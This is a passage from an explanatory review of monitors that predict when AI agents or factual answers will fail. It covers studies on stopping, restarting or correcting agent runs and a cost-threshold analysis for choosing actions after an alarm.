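A false alarm does less harm if the agent gets a second attempt. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, trained a monitor with 0.6 billion parameters that reads a programming issue and the agent's last eight steps. When they allowed it to stop 5 per cent of successful runs, it saved 15 to 20 per cent of the tokens used by four agents. Failing runs go on longer, and a rule that only counted steps saved 10 to 12 per cent under the same limit, so the difference in length accounts for more than half of the monitor's saving.

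They then used the alarms to restart the same model. In one version, the new run started from scratch. In the other, it also received the code changes from the stopped run, which it could inspect, apply or ignore. The second version let the old run finish its current edits before stopping. With the limit set at 25 per cent of successful runs, the monitor stopped about 23 failing runs and 16 sound ones out of every 100 runs by Qwen3.6-27B. The table shows what happened to them.

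| Restart | Failing runs rescued | Sound runs lost | Change in success rate | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 20.2% of 23, or 4.6 | 27.5% of 16, or 4.4 | +0.2 points | 18.2% |
| With the saved changes | 28.9% of 23, or 6.6 | 8.8% of 16, or 1.4 | +5.2 points | 43.8% |

Restarting from scratch barely helped because the new runs lost about as many good results as they added. Four fifths of the failing runs failed again, as one would expect if many of the alarms occurred on hard issues. Saved changes helped mainly by protecting the sound runs, since the new agent could continue from work that was already correct. The test covered only 100 issues, with five runs each. For a weaker agent, Qwen3.5-9B, raising the limit from 10 to 25 per cent used slightly more tokens and did not improve results further.

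### Interrupting a run without ending it

Some systems try to correct a run while it continues. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of doing this. When a monitor predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's instructions. If *r* is now the share of failing runs that this rescues and *d* the share of successful runs that it spoils, the success rate changes by

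*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*

where *p* is the failure rate without intervention. Intervening helps when *p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*), which is the stopping rule with *d* in place of *C* and *r* in place of *G*.

The monitor had an AUROC of 0.94 on runs it hadn't seen in training. On questions that combine several facts, its interventions still lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64 per cent to between 35 and 39 per cent, but they lowered GLM-4.7's by at most 4 points.

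On a household simulation where agents nearly always failed, intervention helped slightly. In a trial of 50 tasks, it rescued about 12 per cent of Qwen-3-8B's failing runs and spoiled 56 per cent of its successful ones. At those rates, intervention helps only if the agent fails more than 82 per cent of the time, and this agent failed 89 per cent of the time. In the full test, the best version raised the success rate from 5.8 to 8.6 per cent. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a small trial like this before switching on any intervention. They also estimate that even perfect prediction would add only 4 to 8 points, because agents often fail to use a correction. In Akarlar's patching experiments on short answers, a single correction also rarely rescued a wrong run.

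Wang and colleagues also found that the effect depends on the agent when they tested a method that sends feedback from a stronger model. It raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate by 4.2 points but lowered the more capable Qwen3.6-27B's by 3.2 points.

### Choosing an action for a factual answer

Stopping a short factual answer saves little compute. The benefit is preventing the harm a false statement would do, which is possible only before someone reads and believes it. A system can allow time for this by delaying the display slightly. If it shows each sentence only after the model has finished it, an alarm on the last word of a false date still comes before the reader sees the date. Detecting an error after the model writes it can then provide much of the benefit of predicting it beforehand, though the text appears more slowly.

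The right threshold depends on the action. Suppose a correct birthday for Noether is worth 8 units to the user, a false one does 2 units of harm, and no answer is worth 0. A new run subtracts 0.2 units and fails 40 per cent of the time. A search subtracts 0.5 units and asking a person subtracts 3, and both always produce the right date.

| Action after an alarm | *C*, loss if the answer was right | *G*, gain if it was wrong | Threshold |
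|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the answer | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Start a new run | 4.2 | 5.8 | 0.42 |
| Ask a person | 3 | 7 | 0.30 |
| Search for the date | 0.5 | 9.5 | 0.05 |

Before the first token, the risk for this question is 0.4. That is high enough to justify a search or a question to a person, but too low to justify a new run or withholding the answer. A new run is worthwhile only when the current run's risk exceeds the failure rate of a fresh attempt plus a small amount for the extra computation. In the example where drawing "on" instead of "in" raised the risk from 0.5 to 0.95, a restart right after that word would be worthwhile.

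The measured results for factual text fit this order, although no study has compared all the actions on the same answers. When Obeso and colleagues withheld suspicious short answers, they also withheld about half of the correct ones. Rewriting does less damage. When the checker built by Harary and colleagues raises a false alarm, the model usually just writes a different word, and the summary remains usable.

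Searching and asking a person look best in the table partly because they are assumed never to fail. A search that returns a page about the wrong person can replace a correct date with a false one, which raises *C*. People also have limited time. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, a service that produces a million sound answers a day would send them 50,000 of those to check. Baidya and colleagues list handing over to a person among the possible responses to an alarm but didn't measure how well it works.

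### Use in products

No developer seems to have said publicly that it runs a monitor of this kind for factual errors in a product. The companies closest to doing so have published research on other failures. Baidya and colleagues, most of whom work at Intuit, tested their monitor on a private collection of completed customer-support conversations. Vasudev and colleagues, at the company Writer, ran their interventions live, but only on benchmark tasks. Some companies may use such monitors without saying so, but they have published no figures on how often the alarms are right or how many correct answers users lose.
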